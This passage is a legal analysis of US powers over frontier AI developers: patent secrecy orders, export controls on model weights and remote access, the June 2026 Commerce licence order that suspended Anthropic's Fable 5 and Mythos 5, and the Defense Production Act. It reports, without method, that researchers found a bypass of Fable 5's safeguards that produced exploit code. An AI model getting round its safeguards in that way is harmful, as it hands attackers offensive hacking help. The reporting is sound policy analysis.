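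A secrecy order would do less good if another laboratory had made the same discovery. Something close to this happened in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If only one company had applied for a patent and received a secrecy order, the other company's researchers could have published their own proof without breaking the order, provided they did not know about it, because the criminal penalty applies only to people who do.

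In their joint statement, the companies also say that they reported the weaknesses promptly and have been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government. This sounds more like a negotiated delay in publishing the details than one imposed under either statute, although companies under legal pressure might say the same. By contrast, Anthropic published its separate lattice results in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that even then Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, complained that there had been "little reason to keep it secret for so long".

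### Looking for either law in the record

No public record shows that officials have used the Atomic Energy Act to prosecute an AI developer or to stop a model's release. A contested injunction would normally leave a court file, so the lack of one is some evidence that there has been no such case. It is much weaker evidence that officials have never mentioned the Act in a private warning, and such a warning might be enough to make a company change its plans.

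No public record ties a secrecy order to a frontier model or its findings. In fiscal 2024, the Patent Office reported no new "John Doe" orders, which cover privately funded inventions. If that count is correct, no privately funded AI invention received a new order that year. The year's 356 new orders could still include an AI invention made under a military contract, because the official table lists the agency that requested each order but not the subject. The NSA requested two of the orders, after requesting none in the previous four years. Those two might concern AI or something unrelated, such as radio equipment.

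FAS called an earlier set of these statistics "opaque and unrevealing" for much the same reason. The latest official table ends in 2024, so it can't show whether any of the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 received a secrecy order. If a laboratory had filed for a patent on one of those discoveries and received an order, later statistics would count the order without naming the laboratory or the discovery.

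## Export controls on model weights, access and outputs

Export controls can apply to a private AI company even if it does no nuclear work and files no patents. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the government the power to require export licences, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Before June 2026, the usual reading of export controls was that a company exported a model when it sent the weights abroad, but not when it let a foreigner use the model over the internet. In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, the Commerce Department treated such access as an export too.

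### What the regulations cover

The EAR apply to commodities (physical goods), software and technology. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, if it originated there, or if a foreign company made it with enough controlled American content or with certain American technology. Most such items need no licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry a code. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and usually need a licence only for an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a forbidden use, such as work on missiles.

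"Technology" has a narrower meaning in export control law than in ordinary speech. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statute, which covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The EAR instead use the word "required", which they define as the part of the information peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance. Under both wordings, information counts as technology only in relation to another item. Drawings for a controlled machine tool qualify easily, but it is much harder to name the item for which a general-purpose language model is required. The EAR's definition does list "models" as a form of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before anyone had such systems in mind.

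A company "releases" technology or source code when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange. A release inside the United States is treated as an export to the person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, if an Indian engineer in California reads controlled source code, that counts as an export to India. Permanent residents and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so letting the same engineer run the program without seeing its source code is not a deemed export.

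Two exclusions remove information from the EAR entirely. The first covers unclassified technology and software that has been published, meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on, for example through a website, a library or an open conference. The second covers results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The definition of fundamental research resembles the one in President Reagan's 1985 directive and requires that the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Company scientists can rely on this exclusion, as professors can, but only while they remain free to publish.

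### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS (2025) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list as a computer technology, under entry 4E091. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls these the first export controls on model weights.

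The entry covered any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for ability. This measure is practical because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

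Open-weight models were exempt, consistent with the general exclusion for published information. They could also raise the threshold above which closed models needed a licence. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. For example, if the best open-weight model was as good as a system that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it exceeded the basic threshold. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

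The rule required a licence to export weights above the threshold to any destination, but companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive them without applying for one, as long as they stored the weights securely and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Officials would normally refuse applications to send weights to companies based anywhere else. The rule also exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of American and partner-country companies, so a laboratory in San Francisco did not need a licence for each foreign engineer who worked on its model.

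The control extended to weights that a company produced abroad using advanced chips subject to the EAR, and to fine-tuned versions of those weights. BIS also warned cloud providers that if they helped a customer from outside the partner countries train such a model, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would publish a formal rescission and a replacement.

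The formal rescission took another eighteen months. BIS sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of the framework on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The weight control remained in the Code of Federal Regulations during this time. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the instruction not to enforce was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. A press release would have given an exporter uncertain protection if later officials had decided to enforce the control.

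BIS removed the framework, including the weight control, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (The Legal 500, *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access To Advanced U.S. AI*, 2026). No entry on the control list now names model weights. The weight control is good evidence that officials were willing to restrict weights, but it is little evidence of how such a restriction would work, because the government stopped enforcement before any company had to comply.

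### Why using a model was not an export

Whether a foreign customer's use of a model through an application programming interface (API) is an export depends on how the EAR treat cloud computing. BIS addressed this treatment in three advisory opinions, which are its written answers to companies' questions.

In its 2009 opinion, BIS reasoned that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In its 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, it didn't need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who maintained the system. In 2014 BIS applied similar reasoning to software that customers run remotely without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions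 were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

The Diffusion Rule's guidelines for approved foreign data centres likewise stated that API access to models was "not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if BIS put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. To prevent access from becoming a transfer of the weights, the guidelines also required operators to limit how fast data could leave any interface to the weights, and to add protections wherever an attacker could extract the weights within six months.

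Export controls can still apply to what the model writes. If a foreign customer asks for help with a controlled jet-engine part and the answer contains technology required to make it, the answer could itself be an export. Under Just Security's argument, the developer would be the exporter. A licence requirement for such an answer would depend on its content and destination, so it gives officials no general power to bar foreigners from using the model.

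The opinions have a weakness as precedent. BIS wrote them about rented computers and ordinary software, before anyone sold a service that could write working attack code on request. An agency can also change its advice. But companies have built their businesses on the existing advice for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If BIS did change its position, a court would at least want to know why.

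### The bill that would add remote access

Congress has considered giving BIS the missing power outright. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the Commerce Department control, alongside exports. It defines the term by several conditions:

1. A foreign person gets access to an item subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA.
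2. The access runs through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location.
3. The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
4. The Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's supporters were mainly concerned with chips. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argued that Chinese companies could rent computing power that they were not allowed to buy. But the definition covers any "item", so it could include a frontier model if the model or its weights count as one. It would also seem to cover a foreign engineer in California who logs in to a server in Virginia, because the conditions concern her nationality and distance from the machine. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed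 of planned rules, in classified briefings if necessary, but would not need their approval.

The bill is not law. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and a companion bill has sponsors from both parties. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 17 November 2026) reported that senators were still considering other proposals on export licences and chip tracking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push in Congress to put stricter export controls into the year-end defence bill. Unless Congress passes the House text in some form before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

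Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS currently lacks power over remote access, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the agency already had. The inference is reasonable, but legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber does not change the statute. WilmerHale offers stronger evidence by pointing out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the authority.

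The November 2026 rule that repealed the weight control also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers also need a licence if the remote access is used to train or supply models for such companies. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

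The rule's requirements apply to exported chips and the data centres that hold them. It does not appear to affect a foreign customer who sends questions to a model running in Virginia.

### Tools for acting quickly

Adding an entry to the control list can take months or years. BIS has faster methods, partly because ECRA exempts the agency's decisions from the usual duty to give public notice and invite comments.

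The quickest tool is a letter to a single company, known as an is-informed letter. The company must comply on receipt, and BIS need not publish the letter. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about products bound for China. One covered the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The public learned of that letter because Nvidia had to warn its investors about the lost sales.

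BIS can send such a letter only under a section of the EAR that allows it, and the sections specify different risks. Section 744.22(b), for example, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It covers "any item subject to the EAR", so BIS can use it for something that has never been on the control list. But a company must still be exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item. On the pre-2026 reading, a letter could require a licence for weights that the company planned to send abroad, but not for API access, which didn't count as an export.

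Section 4817 of ECRA addresses emerging and foundational technologies, which are roughly new technologies and older ones on which others depend. Officials from several departments must first identify those that are essential to national security. They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology and how a control would affect American research. Under section 4817(b)(1), Commerce can then apply interim controls, including by informing a single company that it needs a licence. Identification is the difficult step for frontier models, because the statute provides for public notice and comment at that stage, and Commerce would risk a lawsuit if it sent a letter to one company without completing it.

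The third method is a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS thinks it should control but has not yet fitted into a regular entry. The Y stands for the letter that marks the type of item, such as D for software. An entry expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item elsewhere on the list. In January 2020, before anyone had proposed the category for frontier models, BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada.

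Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 again once it has identified which technical features of a model cause concern. This would be slower than a letter and would reveal some of American officials' concerns to foreign governments, but every developer would learn the threshold at the same time and could check its own models against it. With letters, competitors learn that a capability is considered too dangerous to export only when someone discloses the restriction or a product disappears from the market.

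### One company, three acts

Suppose that in March 2026 a company in San Francisco owns a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to send the weights to its subsidiary in London, give a bank in São Paulo an API key, and publish a paper containing a proof that the model wrote. The proof, taken from the earlier test case, shows that a widely used cipher is weak. The subsidiary, the bank and their planned uses are all innocent.

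Sending the weights to London is an export because the file leaves the country, even though the sender owns the recipient. But the company probably needs no licence. As of March 2026, no enforced entry on the control list covers model weights, and Britain isn't a destination for which unlisted items need a licence. The unenforced Diffusion Rule is still in the regulations, and its text requires a licence for this model, but its exception for American companies would let the London office receive the weights if it stored them securely. The answer changes if the office is in an embargoed country, or if BIS has sent the company an is-informed letter about these weights.

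Giving the bank an API key needs no licence either, but for a different reason. The weights stay on the company's servers and the bank only sends questions and gets answers, so nothing on the control list leaves the United States. The EAR also restrict the transfer of "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys, that lets somebody read protected technology or software. This restriction doesn't cover the API key, which lets the bank question the model but not read the weights. The company must still obey Treasury sanctions, and it can't knowingly help a customer build a missile.

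When the company posts the paper on a public website, the proof becomes published information and falls outside the EAR, so the company needs no licence even though anyone in China or Russia can read it. The exclusion depends on whether the public can get the information, so it applies even though a machine wrote the proof.

The rules for code that carries out the attack are slightly more complicated, because the control list includes software for breaking codes and the 1990s litigation over encryption code left a special rule for publishing such software. Source code that anyone can download is not subject to the EAR, but for some non-standard cryptography the author must first notify BIS and the NSA by emailing them the web address or a copy. The author does not have to wait for permission.

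Before publication, the researchers can usually send the draft to a co-author in Paris under the fundamental research exclusion, as long as they intend to publish and are free to do so. If the NSA asks them to hold the paper back and they agree, they have accepted a national security restriction, and the exclusion does not cover the draft while the restriction lasts. If the proof then counts as technology required for a code-breaking product on the control list, they could need a licence to show it to the co-author, or even to a foreign colleague in the next office.

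## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. For years before the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. Both sides confirmed the order in public and reporters obtained copies of the letters, but the reasons for it are still in dispute.

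### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which defenders had already been using Mythos Preview.

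Lutnick's letter arrived that Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report, reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the central demand, a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The licence requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. It could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

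The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking it at login would not have been enough, because many businesses build the models into their own tools and pass along requests from their staff and customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies about this kind of indirect access. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models that night and left its other models running.

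It isn't clear how long Anthropic had to comply. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts it at roughly 90 minutes but gives no source. Anthropic wrote only that the order took effect immediately.

Anthropic's staff then met officials several times, and on 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so a French engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards.

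On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and announced the withdrawal on X. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Published accounts give the length of the episode as 18 or 19 days, depending on what they count. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days and dates the return of public access to 30 June, but Anthropic's notice gives 1 July. The organisations on the annex waited about two weeks for Mythos 5. Some early coverage said Fable 5 returned around 18 or 19 June. Tech Jacks Solutions withdrew its report of that return because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

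### The government's account

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick stated a legal conclusion with almost no supporting facts. According to Freifeld's Reuters report, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. He didn't say what had gone wrong since the models' launch three days earlier.

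David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. By his account, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks described what the bypass made possible as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the order as a reluctant last resort. An unnamed official also told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

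Only the administration's side has said that officials made an earlier request, that Anthropic turned it down, and that the bypass was grave.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI, which tests frontier models.

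### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also says that by the evening of 12 June officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known software flaws. Its statement that day doesn't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. The omission leaves the two sides without an agreed account of what happened between 9 and 12 June, though it doesn't disprove Sacks's version.

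The company also pointed to its testing before the launch, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable.

Anthropic's account of 30 June gave details missing from the first statement. According to this account, the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. In one case in that report, Fable 5 had identified a flaw and also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

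If that comparison is sound, the order kept very little capability from foreign users, at least for the reported technique. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the flaws in one report. A weaker model can match a stronger one on easy problems and still fail on hard ones. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 runs on the same underlying system. The two sides disagree about how much of that ability the bypass released, and outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the Amazon report.

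Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems at odds with Kessler's testimony that CAISI is where Commerce assesses such risks. CAISI may have reached its view only during the later talks, or someone else in government may have judged the risk differently. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the findings.

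Neither account fully explains why Commerce acted against only one company. The Amazon report concerned Fable 5, which is a reason to start with that model. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* records speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, given that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. That speculation is based on the timing and on the bad relations between Anthropic and the government, and no public document confirms it.

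### What Anthropic promised

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell officials about malicious activity.

Anthropic's own list is more concrete. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers on hand during the tests. It would notify officials of significant bypasses of the safeguards and let them test each fix. It also offered computing power and dedicated staff for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard. It's unclear how closely this list matches what Anthropic agreed with Lutnick, because the detailed terms of the three commitments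 haven't been disclosed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, with the government's involvement, to screen requests. The company reports that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out that the company also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. This data might allow it to obey a similar order in the future without cutting off Americans.

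Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal. Anthropic can sell Fable 5 without a licence, but Lutnick could stop it again with a single letter. On the day the controls ended, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which further Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them.

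At the House hearing, a member asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler came close to warning other developers in his answer. He said that those that stay outside the review process in the president's June order have now seen that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### The first legal ground: interim controls on new technology

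Lutnick cited two provisions, including section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. HEAL Security reports that the department had never before used this provision against a commercially available AI model.

In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process for identifying such a technology and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Kessler later told the House that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. That reasonably describes how BIS normally handles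 such letters, but it doesn't answer the members' question about the process for identifying the technology.

Lutnick also had to treat the models as "technology" in the narrow legal sense, which requires a link to some other item. Mayer Brown notes that he didn't name that item, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

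The department had some grounds for acting quickly. Congress provided for interim controls because some technologies move faster than rulemaking, and a system that can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human is a natural candidate. A public consultation would have taken months, with the model on sale throughout. Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for an order of this kind. But urgency is a better argument for a quick identification than for none, because the requirement would do very little if officials could skip it whenever they were in a hurry.

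### The second legal ground: military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the government require a licence because of the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. This power applies whether or not the item is on the control list, so the lack of an entry for AI models didn't prevent its use.

The difficulty is the order's breadth. Just Security explains that Commerce has usually sent is-informed letters about sales to particular customers, such as chip sales to specific buyers in China. The June order applied worldwide, to every foreign person and every use, and Mayer Brown calls such a broad requirement on these grounds "without precedent". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

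The government's best reply rests on the word "diversion." A foreign intelligence service would use a front company in a friendly country or a stolen password, and a ban limited to China and Russia would miss both. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. Lutnick's later letters fit this reasoning, since in both he tied the relaxation to a new evaluation of diversion risks.

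Even so, nationality is a crude test for diversion. The order shut out Canadian programmers who had no intention of diverting the model, while a front company could have hired an American to use it. Requiring Anthropic to verify its customers' identities and watch for suspicious use would have addressed the stated risk more directly. The order's breadth is therefore hard to justify under section 744.22(b), though a court might well have deferred to the department's judgement about national security.

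### Whether using a model is an export

Under either provision, Lutnick could require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. For a foreign person inside the United States, only a "release" of technology or source code counts.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a customer who sends a question and receives an answer hasn't received the model's technology, since the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

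Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way, so access can leak something valuable. The essay compares this with machine-readable object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

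Rozenshtein suggests that some of the models' answers might themselves count as technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. This theory avoids the problem of release, because a foreign user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick applied the requirement to the two models, not to any kind of output. To defend a total ban on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute.

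The government's policy argument is easier to accept than its reading of the law. As Just Security observes, a foreign adversary may need only access to a model, not its weights, to benefit from its abilities. This is a good reason for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, but it doesn't show that Commerce already had the power to restrict such access.

Lutnick's legal case was strongest for the Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. This small group has access to the technology itself, so letting a foreign engineer do that work is probably a release. Yet Rozenshtein warned that those engineers may have been the people best placed to repair the safeguards. The exemption of 26 June included Anthropic's foreign staff, so Lutnick gave up this part of the order.

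Anthropic might have argued that Fable 5 was already published and therefore outside the regulations. Although the Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible, it looks weak because users could ask Fable 5 questions but were never free to copy the model or pass it on.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, which may have made a long fight with its regulator unattractive.

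One of Anthropic's customers sued instead. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and was building the model into its products. It also employed developers who worked from Canada, so even a perfect nationality filter would have shut out part of its team. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that the shutdown was not Anthropic's own choice, because the company had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences".

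Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that the models are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after the controls ended (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No court ruled on the dispute, so the case sets no precedent. If Commerce sends another such letter, the next plaintiff will have to start over, and a short order may end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

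### What the order did and didn't restrict

The order imposed a licence requirement that limited who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate the people the order covered from those it didn't, so the result was a shutdown. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the order as allowing US citizens to use the models in theory but banning everyone in practice.

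Lutnick's order restricted access to the models but did not classify any information. BIS doesn't publish its is-informed letters, but Anthropic announced this one within hours and discussed its contents openly. The order also did not forbid anyone to publish what the models had already produced. If, on 10 June, Fable 5 had written the proof against the cipher from the earlier test case, the researcher could still have posted it on a public website on 13 June, when neither she nor her readers could use the model.

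### Effects on customers and allies

There are few firm figures for how many people the suspension affected. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 was three days old, so the figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it. According to Spencer Fane, business customers' contracts typically offered credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, and the 18-day suspension fell between the two.

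Security teams lost a tool they had been using for defence. In an open letter, over 80 security specialists and executives, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Axios reports that the loss hindered the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, though it doesn't name the countries or say how many flaws went unfixed. The 26 June exemption did little for foreign partners, because Anthropic restored Mythos 5 at that point only to a set of US organisations. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

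Foreign competitors saw a chance to win customers who were worried about export controls. Sakana, a Japanese AI laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. The advertisement does not show how many customers switched.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained it had become worse. The new classifier could explain part of this, since it sends more requests to an older model, but the complaints alone don't establish the cause.

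## Emergency, trade and procurement powers

Congress has also given the executive branch broad powers over wartime production, foreign transactions and government purchasing. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report on their largest models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon used purchasing law to exclude Anthropic from its systems. These powers are poorly suited to keeping a discovery secret, but officials can use them to make it expensive for a company to refuse what the government wants.

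### The Defense Production Act

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950, amid worries about supplies for the Korean War. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains that the president can use the act to make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. The act also provides for loans and other incentives to raise production, and for voluntary agreements with industry. Presidents have since used it for Covid supplies, baby formula and natural gas deliveries in California. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that the act has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

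The government can also use the Act to collect information from companies in industries that matter to defence. In October 2023 President Biden invoked it in Executive Order 14110 to require reports from AI developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers were about to begin submitting this information. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

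The reporting duty gave officials information but did not stop a developer from sharing it with anyone else. The laboratory in the test case could have reported its proof against the cipher and still published it the same day. The Act's confidentiality rule applies to officials, who generally may not publish data that a company gives them in confidence.

The Act's allocation power comes closer to a restriction. In some circumstances the president can direct how suppliers divide scarce materials, services and facilities among customers. An official might argue that a developer must reserve a model, or the computers that run it, for defence work. Other customers would then lose access, although everyone could still discuss what the model can do. No administration is known to have tried this with a frontier model.

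On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he might invoke the Act to make the company provide Claude without its limits on military use. Hegseth never carried out the threat. The press reported it first, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later recounted it, based on a statement by an Anthropic executive that the government did not dispute.

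Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. How much Hegseth was demanding depends on how Anthropic's limits worked. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that developers train safety into a model, so removing it produces a fundamentally different system. On that view, Hegseth was threatening to regulate the model's design. But the California court found that the disputed limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If so, the company could have met much of the demand by deleting a clause, although its training might still have made the model refuse some tasks.

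### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

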